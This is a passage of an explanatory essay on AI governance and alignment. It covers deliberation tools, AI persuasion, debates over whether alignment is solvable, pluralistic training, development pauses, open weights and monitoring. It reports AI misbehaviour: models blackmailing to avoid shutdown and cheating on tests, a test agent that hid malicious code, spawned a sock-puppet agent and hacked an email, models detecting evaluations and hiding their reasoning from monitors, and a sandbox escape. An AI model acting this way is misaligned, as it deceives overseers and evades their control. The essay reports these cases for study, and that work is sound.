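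Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements meant to win the whole group's support, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose the statements it shows the group. Members criticise the leading statement, then vote on revised versions that the system writes from their criticisms.

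The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who were also participants, 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points during the process, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority view. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

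A professional mediator might have done better than an amateur, and 56% is a modest lead. Group members exchanged written opinions through the system without talking to one another, so they had little chance to build the trust that a lasting compromise needs. The machine also does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

People can also endorse a statement because it is vague, as many do with calls for fair taxes or sustainable development. A harder test would be to have groups agree on a number, such as a tax rate or a speed limit, and check a year later whether they still accept it.

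### Persuasion is not settlement

If the only aim were to bring opinions together, governments could use AI to persuade people instead of asking them to deliberate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

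An AI that can beat a debating champion can do so for whichever side it is told to argue. Suppose it persuades 60% of a town to ban cars from the centre, but could have persuaded 60% to let them in. The council would learn more from that majority about who was paying for the AI than about what residents want. The losers would have good reason to reject the result, and they could hire the same AI to reverse it.

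Persuasive arguments may be inaccurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Someone who changes sides because of a false claim has not resolved a disagreement about values, and may change back after learning the truth.

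The Dallas voters also changed their minds after other people tried to influence them, but they knew who had organised the meeting, heard both sides and could question the experts. Those who changed their minds could therefore explain why and defend the way it happened. The Habermas Machine meets some of these conditions, since it works from the participants' own opinions and lets them reject what it writes. A city that secretly used AI to talk drivers into a higher congestion charge would meet none of them. It might win the vote, but drivers who found out would resent the deception as well as the charge.

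## Whether AI alignment is a problem that can be solved

*AI alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend. Engineers cannot yet guarantee, for example, that a system built to persuade voters will argue for what its owner wants. People also use the term for the question of whose aims an AI system should pursue. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls these the technical and normative parts of alignment. Engineers might solve the technical part even if people argue about the normative part forever.

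### Two questions under one name

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI trained to maximise its score drove in circles and never finished the race. The failure was purely technical, since nobody wanted the boat to go in circles.

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot and instructs it not to discuss contraception. If a pupil gets an answer anyway by calling the question a biology project, the chatbot has a technical fault, and engineers can test whether the next version does better. But some parents will think the school should never have made the rule, while others will have chosen the school because of rules like it. A chatbot that always obeyed would not settle their disagreement. It might even make the disagreement worse, because pupils could no longer get round the rule.

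Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values people choose later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That suits moral theories such as utilitarianism, under which people should maximise something, better than it suits rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. A training method can therefore favour one side of a moral dispute before anyone has debated it. Engineers also can't avoid choosing values by having an AI learn them from human behaviour, because somebody must decide whose behaviour it should learn from.

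Gabriel's worry about rights has weakened since 2020, because language models gain an understanding of human values from their training text. Anthropic can now train its Claude models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, but it still has to decide which principles to include.

### The evidence that engineers can solve the technical part

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025, when companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. The resulting models cheated on programming tests and lied, and in experiments most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

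Later models did much better on an automated audit, which Leike considers the best available measure. In the audit, one AI model tries to draw the model being tested into misbehaving by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only if people come to harm. A separate model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

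Leike was most encouraged that simple remedies worked. His colleagues made some new training examples and adjusted the rewards to stop behaviour like the blackmail. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and had stayed there.

Leike calls the audit very imperfect, and he works for Anthropic, which sells the models the audit tests. A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that a set of training data made its Opus 4.5 model more likely to suspect it was being tested. After Anthropic removed that data, the model suspected tests less often and behaved better, so Leike concluded that awareness of tests explained little of the progress.

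He agrees that the hardest part remains unsolved. People can still understand what today's models produce, but they won't be able to check a system far more capable than they are. His plan is to build an AI about as good as people at alignment research, whose work people can still follow, and have it work out how to align its more powerful successors.

A reader of Leike's post objected that human science corrects itself partly because different researchers make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the serious flaws in a piece of research. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the flaws. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10%. Using models from several companies would help, but less so if they were trained on much the same text.

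### Doubts about difficulty

Some researchers are even more optimistic than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), a round-up of researchers' views, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for optimism is that companies have improved their models in small steps and learned from each failure, whereas researchers once feared they would get only one attempt.

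In the same article, however, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks many of today's methods will fail once models far exceed human abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Experts at the company draw different conclusions from much the same evidence.

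In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a starker warning in a series of lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now regard the technique as a band-aid, because it rewards a model for getting a high score instead of for helping people.

Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

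Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as possible. Christiano meant a takeover in which AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Like Leike, he hopes that AI systems will help find a solution.

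Two developments since Leike wrote have weakened his case. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano told his audience AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour in response. In a test by AISI, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good results in such tests are now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the AISI finding does not prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

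The other development affects Leike's plan to have people check the work of an AI researcher. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

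All these doubts are about whether engineers will succeed, and whether they will succeed in time. Anthropic did not want its agent to deceive a GitHub maintainer, and neither did the maintainer. Leike and Christiano would both welcome a system that does what people ask in the way they mean it, even when nobody can check. If someone built one and showed that it worked, the two would have nothing left to argue about on this point. The technical part of alignment therefore has the kind of end state that makes a problem solvable.

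A problem can be solvable and still go unsolved until it is too late. Albany could install its filters, count the deaths and change the design if too many people were still dying. After an AI takeover, people would have no chance to correct the design. Controlling a system far more capable than people may also be impossible. Even then, the technical problem would not be perennial, because the failure would not come from a conflict of values. The remedy would be not to build such systems, rather than to seek a compromise between competing ideas of a reliable machine.

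### Whether "solving alignment" is a category mistake

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025) argues that expecting a clever research paper to solve alignment is a category mistake, an error about what kind of thing something is. The essay compares this to expecting a paper to deliver permanent marital bliss. People maintain a marriage, or peace between countries, by continual negotiation.

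According to the essay, there is no single "we" for AI to be aligned with. A system could follow its users, the company's shareholders, a majority of voters, its developers or some objective morality. These aims conflict, and each has its own dangers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was excessively flattering. Positive feedback from users had helped to make it so, and many users rated it highly.

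The essay also argues that what alignment requires keeps changing. Parents have to adjust as their children grow up, and a spouse may want different things after twenty years. People and AI systems will keep changing too, so the essay predicts that alignment will need constant correction.

One critic replied that a system good at managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. This is a fair answer to the argument about change, but a weaker one to the argument about conflict. A skilled mediator might keep the parents at the school talking to each other, but as long as the chatbot has one rule for everybody, some of them will not get the rule they want.

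Another reader pointed out that most societies already have a working answer to whose wishes count. Healthy adults may run their own lives as long as they don't harm others, and AI companies' rules for users are similar. This principle probably covers most of what people ask a chatbot to do, but it doesn't settle cases where people disagree about what counts as harm or who can be harmed, as they do over abortion.

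The essay's moving-target argument is its weaker one. Ongoing work makes a problem perennial only if people disagree about what the work should achieve. Albany's engineers had to maintain their filters and watch for new pollution, but that did not make clean water a matter of endless negotiation.

### Three ways for a system to be misaligned

The philosopher Travis LaCroix also thinks that talk of solving alignment involves a category mistake, but for a different reason. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from an idea in economics. A "principal", such as an employer, gives a task to an "agent", such as an employee, who may not do what the principal wants. LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent and says that misalignment can come from three sources:

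- *Objectives.* The goal in the software may differ from the real one. Police who want to predict crime may train a model on arrests, but arrests also reflect where officers have patrolled. The model then sends them back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests.
- *Information.* People may be unable to see what a system is doing or check whether it has done what they wanted.
- *Principals.* The people who own, use or live with a system may want different things from it.

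LaCroix concludes that alignment is a class of problems, so nobody can solve it once and for all. For example, a system may serve its owner perfectly while harming everyone else. He would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. He also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow goal and directly affects few people.

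Even if alignment is a class of problems, people may be able to solve some of them. Infectious disease is also a class of problems, and Albany solved one of them when it dealt with the typhoid in its water. Better crime data would help with faulty objectives, and independent audits would help people see what a system is doing. LaCroix replies that poor information often results from company secrecy, which engineers cannot fix. But governments can require companies to disclose more, just as cheap public loans ended a deadlock over drains that engineers could not resolve. Of LaCroix's three sources of misalignment, only the conflict between principals necessarily involves a disagreement over ends.

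LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure how far a system falls short of a complicated goal, because anyone with such a measure could use it to write a better goal. This is true of a precise score, but people can often recognise a bad result without a formula for a good one. For example, anyone watching the boat go round in circles could have seen that the result was bad.

Gabriel hoped to handle disagreement among principals by finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first deciding which morality is true. He suggested drawing these principles from widely shared ideas such as human rights, from what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, or from voting, although Arrow's theorem limits what any voting method can do. LaCroix accepts that a fair procedure can reduce conflict over who decides, but objects that people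 with more power and expertise will have more influence over any real procedure, and that even a fair one would leave faulty objectives and secrecy in place.

### Living without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers writing in a personal capacity, think it is a mistake to search for a single set of human values. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* traces this mistake to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the belief that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up sharing one ethics.

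Leibo and colleagues' main example is "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, and act on that. They see this as a form of Scott Alexander's mistake theory because it treats disagreement about values as an error that better thinking would remove.

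They point to evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which let people cooperate without sharing values. They would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

In practice, they want AI systems to have more information about their situation and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Each community would shape the rules for the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over how AI behaves. An assistant for comedy writers could then make jokes that would be out of place in technical support, whereas a single model for both jobs has to be bland enough for technical support.

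This would help with the school's chatbot, because a religious school and a secular one could have different rules. The arrangement resembles the Peace of Augsburg, which let each prince choose his territory's religion, and it has a similar weakness, since a pupil who disagrees with her parents is in much the same position as a Lutheran under a Catholic prince. People also care about what happens in other communities, and somebody must still set the limits that apply to every community.

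Leibo and colleagues go too far when they treat standards of evidence as just another set of local customs. Typhoid spread through dirty water even when physicians blamed foul air. Leibo and colleagues partly correct this by distinguishing disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

They also take the danger of power-seeking AI seriously, but would put more effort into institutions that stop any person or system from becoming dominant than into perfecting each system's aims. These institutions may be too weak. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI trying to escape human control could set people with conflicting goals against one another. A society that lives peacefully with disagreement would still need engineers to solve the technical problem.

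### Training models on disagreement

LaCroix objects that the usual training methods aim at average preferences and so lose legitimate differences between people. Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* try to preserve these differences. In jury learning, for example, a model predicts how each of various people would judge an answer, and a developer can then decide whose judgements should count.

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's preferences the usual methods miss. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy, and compared the answers people preferred with those of 21 leading models. People's preferences varied significantly more than the models' answers did.

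The lack of variety also spoils developers' training data. Developers usually show people several answers from a model and ask which is best. If all the answers take a secular view, a religious person cannot choose a religious one, and recruiting more religious people will not help. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write sets of answers that deliberately differed from one another. When people chose among these answers, training methods learned their varied preferences significantly better. The team then collected almost 200,000 comparisons in the five countries and published them for other developers to use.

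This is progress on a technical problem, but the procedure involves several value choices. To test whether models could learn different preferences, the researchers used two well-known scales of cultural values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Someone whose main concern is the treatment of animals might not show up clearly on either. A developer who uses such data also has to decide how much weight to give each country. India has more than twenty times as many people as Italy, so weighting people equally would produce a very different model from weighting countries equally.

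The developer must then decide what the model should do when people disagree. Suppose 60% of the parents at the school want the chatbot to answer questions about contraception and 40% want it to refuse. The engineers could build either version, and it would work as intended.

| Design | What the chatbot does | How often parents get what they want for their own child |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always answers | 60% |
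| Copy the split | Answers 60% of the time, at random | 52% |
| Set out both views | Answers, and explains why some families object | At most 60% |
| Let each family choose | Follows the parents' instructions | 100% |

Copying the split gives people what they want 52% of the time, because the 60% who want an answer get one 60% of the time and the 40% who want a refusal get one 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). It may be the right design for a model that simulates an opinion poll, but it is a poor way to run a school. Letting each family choose looks better for everyone only if parents care about nobody else's children and the pupils' own wishes don't count.

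A company could ask the public to make such choices. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes proposals for citizens' assemblies to draft the principles that AI systems must follow, and argues that technical fixes alone cannot resolve trade-offs such as fairness against efficiency. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried a simpler version, asking about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's constitution did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

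The organisers had to make value choices before anyone voted. They invited only Americans, wrote some statements to start the discussion, and removed proposals that they considered hateful or irrelevant. The voters formed two main groups with different opinions, and the organisers favoured principles that both groups supported. This stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it also tended to leave out the questions that divided them, where a model most needed guidance.

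Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Members of the public had suggested the principles, but the company chose which ones to use.

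## Sorting the disputes on AI governance agendas

AI companies currently decide which principles their models follow. They also decide how fast to build more capable systems, whether to publish them and how closely to monitor their users. Governments argue about the last three decisions, and each dispute mixes questions that research could answer with questions that it could not.

| Dispute | Fact | Design | Value |
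|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | How much does a delay reduce the danger? | How can rivals slow down together? | How much danger is worth accepting for earlier benefits? |
| Publishing models | What does a published model add to what criminals can already do? | Can developers make a model that resists tampering? | How much misuse is worth accepting for wide access? |
| Monitoring users | How many dangerous people would it catch? | Can a company find them without reading everyone's conversations? | What may anyone look for? |

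### How fast to build

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. No incident forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

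OpenAI's pause that autumn was shorter and had a definite cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had already paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed computer environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

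How long such delays postpone dangerous capabilities is a factual question, and the available estimates are discouraging. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones them by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run while the rest of its research continues.

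Amodei also proposed a waiting period. AI models now do some of the research that produces their successors, so he wants the law to stop companies from using a much more capable new model for that research during its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made their own estimates of what the waits would achieve if companies complied throughout.

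| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that companies lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On these figures, Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two that he hoped pacing might in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

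Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In August its most bullish member gave a 50% chance that AI could replace all human AI researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all its authors expected this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The model's estimates are not precise to the day, but it would have to be badly wrong for a six-week delay to gain a year.

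Some critics want to halt AI development. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compares the industry to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who suggests slowing to 85. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects AI to cure diseases; his father died of one that became curable a few years later.

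Much of this dispute is about facts, though it sounds like a clash of values. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible, if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race. Each would move much closer to the other's policy if convinced that the other was right about the facts. They disagree about whether safety needs a year or two of extra work or many years, and about whether China would agree to slow down.

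Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, so that delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Two people who count this way will agree on whether to delay if they agree on how much the delay would reduce the danger. But someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction, and a patient with a year to live may refuse to count this way at all.

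The design question is how to slow AI development without giving the lead to anyone who doesn't slow down. OpenAI has proposed shared limits, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before building systems past an agreed level. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify that level. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because a cap does not depend on anyone judging a model to be safe.

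### Whether to publish a model's weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's permission. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its much larger model, Large 4, in late October.

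Published models are cheap to use and easy for outside researchers to study. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a foreign supplier cannot cut off a country that depends on one. But the developer can't see what people do with the model or take it back. Safety training offers limited protection, because users can undo it with further training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

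The factual question is how much harm a published model adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should compare what people can do with a published model to what they could already do with a search engine or a closed model. They found that most existing studies of misuse hadn't made that comparison. The answer changes with each release, so even if this year's model adds nothing to a criminal's abilities, next year's might.

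Better design could satisfy both sides to some extent. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training text. The model still did about as well on other subjects, and it resisted long attempts to teach it the missing material. However, it could still use dangerous information in a prompt. Hacking would be harder to filter out, because it relies on much the same skills as ordinary programming.

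China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open releases, and offers simpler licences for future open releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemption for online access fits that aim, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its model. It would also suit a government that wanted to sell AI services while keeping the technology at home.

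Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a model would let a thousand clinics diagnose patients cheaply and would lead to one more serious cyberattack a year. People would still disagree about whether to publish it, and about whether a company should be free to decide. Governments often manage such conflicts by cycling between values, as police departments do, but that works badly here because a government can lift a ban on a release later but can't recall the copies of a published model. This is a good reason to wait for evidence about the most dangerous capabilities before allowing a release, though a weaker one if another country is about to publish a similar model anyway.

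### Monitoring AI use without reading everything

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, but doing so takes away some of its customers' privacy. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues argued in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) that this kind of trade-off is less fundamental than it often appears. Their term *structured transparency* means letting people use information for an agreed purpose without enabling other uses. Similarly, a sniffer dog at an airport shows a guard which bag contains explosives without revealing what is in the others.

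Ordinary sharing makes this difficult. Someone who hands over a copy of a file loses control of it. Facts also come bundled together, so a customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age reveals her address as well. And an official who supervises the use of private data may need supervision too, which gives yet another person access. Trask and colleagues describe five things a good arrangement needs:

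- *Input privacy* lets people compute an answer without seeing the data behind it.
- *Output privacy* stops them from working backwards from the answer to the data.
- *Input verification* shows that the data are genuine.
- *Output verification* shows that the answer came from the agreed calculation.
- *Flow governance* settles who can change the rules about who learns what.

Cryptographers can provide the first of these even when that seems impossible. Suppose three AI companies want to know how many accounts in total have asked their models for help making a nerve agent, but none will reveal its own number. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each rival. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the sum.

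| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's number | 10 | −8 | 2 | 4 |
| Company B's number | −3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Company C's number | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Published sum | 12 | −1 | 2 | 13 |

The companies learn that there were a total of 13 accounts. The pieces are random, so a rival that holds one cannot work out the number it came from. Real systems draw the pieces from a fixed range of numbers that wraps round like a clock. But A and B could add their own numbers, 4 and 7, and subtract the sum from 13 to find C's. This is a failure of output privacy, and adding a small random error to the total would make C's number harder to work out.

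Newer work has applied the idea to AI use without relying on cryptography. Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues described Anthropic's system in *Clio* (2024). A Claude model summarises conversations, leaving out personal details, and sorts the summaries into groups. Staff see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. In a test on invented conversations, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find networks of accounts that were mass-producing spam. The system improves both safety and privacy, but customers still have to trust Anthropic because it holds their conversations. The minimum group size also hides a lone poisoner from staff, along with ordinary customers.

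To find that poisoner, a company has to examine individuals. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 100 million users are planning serious violence, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Engineers can improve the detector, but somebody must still decide how many harmless people's conversations a stranger may read to catch one dangerous person, and when to call the police. OpenAI made such a decision in 2025, when it banned a user over conversations about violence and considered alerting the Canadian police, but concluded there was no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

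Cryptography also can't determine what a system should look for. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its online storage against a list of known images of child abuse. An AI model would turn each photo into a short code, and encryption would hide any matches from Apple until an account had about 30. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

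Many critics accepted that the cryptography was clever but objected that a government could order Apple to search for something else, such as banned political images. Apple promised to refuse such orders, and to use only images listed by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. This limited who could choose the list, but the critics did not believe the limit would hold. Apple postponed the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

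Monitoring is also connected to the dispute over publishing weights, because someone who runs a published model at home has complete privacy and no company can watch for misuse. The stronger published models become, the less a government gains by having companies monitor the use of unpublished ones.

### Audits and halt mechanisms

Outside audits and emergency stops involve much less conflict over ends. Few people want an audit that misses faults or a stop button that fails, so most of the work is in the design. On September 29, 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the ones that Stan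 lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
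| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

The auditors have no deadline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the Accord as "police yourselves". But the companies need outsiders to check their work. Amodei admits that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, the company is still "choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball, 2026).

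But an auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among polluting factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned some factories an auditor paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories then polluted less. AI is harder to measure than factory emissions, but a government could already pay AI auditors from a central fund and have some of their work rechecked. OpenAI supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

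Halt mechanisms are even easier to test. After its autumn pause, OpenAI took its most advanced training off the live internet and set its strongest models to search continually for ways to escape containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an auditor can verify this by timing it.

The auditor can't measure how much risk is acceptable. In its voluntary safety policy, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches a level of danger the company calls Critical, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have crossed one of the company's own red lines. A promise to stop does little good if the people responsible for keeping it disagree about whether the time to stop has come.

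Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers foreseeable risks of a model causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This definition sets a minimum severity but doesn't say what likelihood is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive specified both for major industrial sites in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

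The regulator chose the figure of one in 5,000 by judging what the public would tolerate; engineers could not have derived it from the physics of a chemical plant. Because the regulator published the figure, people who disagreed knew what to challenge. Nobody can yet estimate the corresponding frequency for an AI model with much confidence. OpenAI would like to base decisions about training on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. Nuclear operators use them, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

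Amodei wants the government to be able to block any model that presents an "unacceptable risk", through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that it should have this power but expects contested judgments anyway, because the science of measuring the risks is still so poor. Better science would reduce these disputes but not end them, because what counts as "unacceptable" is partly a value judgment.

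### What each mistake costs

Apple treated a value conflict as a puzzle when it planned to search people's photos. The company worked hard on the method and announced it before the public had agreed that anyone should search them. After Apple dropped the plan, people on the other side of the dispute objected. In 2023 a child-safety group campaigned for Apple to bring the search back, and in 2024 victims of abuse sued the company for abandoning it. Amsterdam's welfare model failed in a similar way when the city refined a definition of fairness for a system that benefit recipients did not want.

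In both cases the decision looked more technical than it was, which made it hard to see who had made it. When a legislature sets a speed limit, drivers who dislike it know whom to vote against. A user whose AI company reports her to the police may never learn that someone chose the threshold for reporting, or who chose it.

The opposite mistake is to excuse neglect of a solvable problem by calling it perennial. AI policy has no equally clear case of this, perhaps because the mistake comes to light only after somebody solves the problem. The nearest case is the software that companies sold to identify a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that three companies' products were wrong about darker-skinned women as much as 34.7% of the time, but hardly ever wrong about lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the products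 again about a year later, each company had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. The errors had been easy to reduce, but there is no sign that the companies had thought them inevitable, and they had probably just not looked for them.

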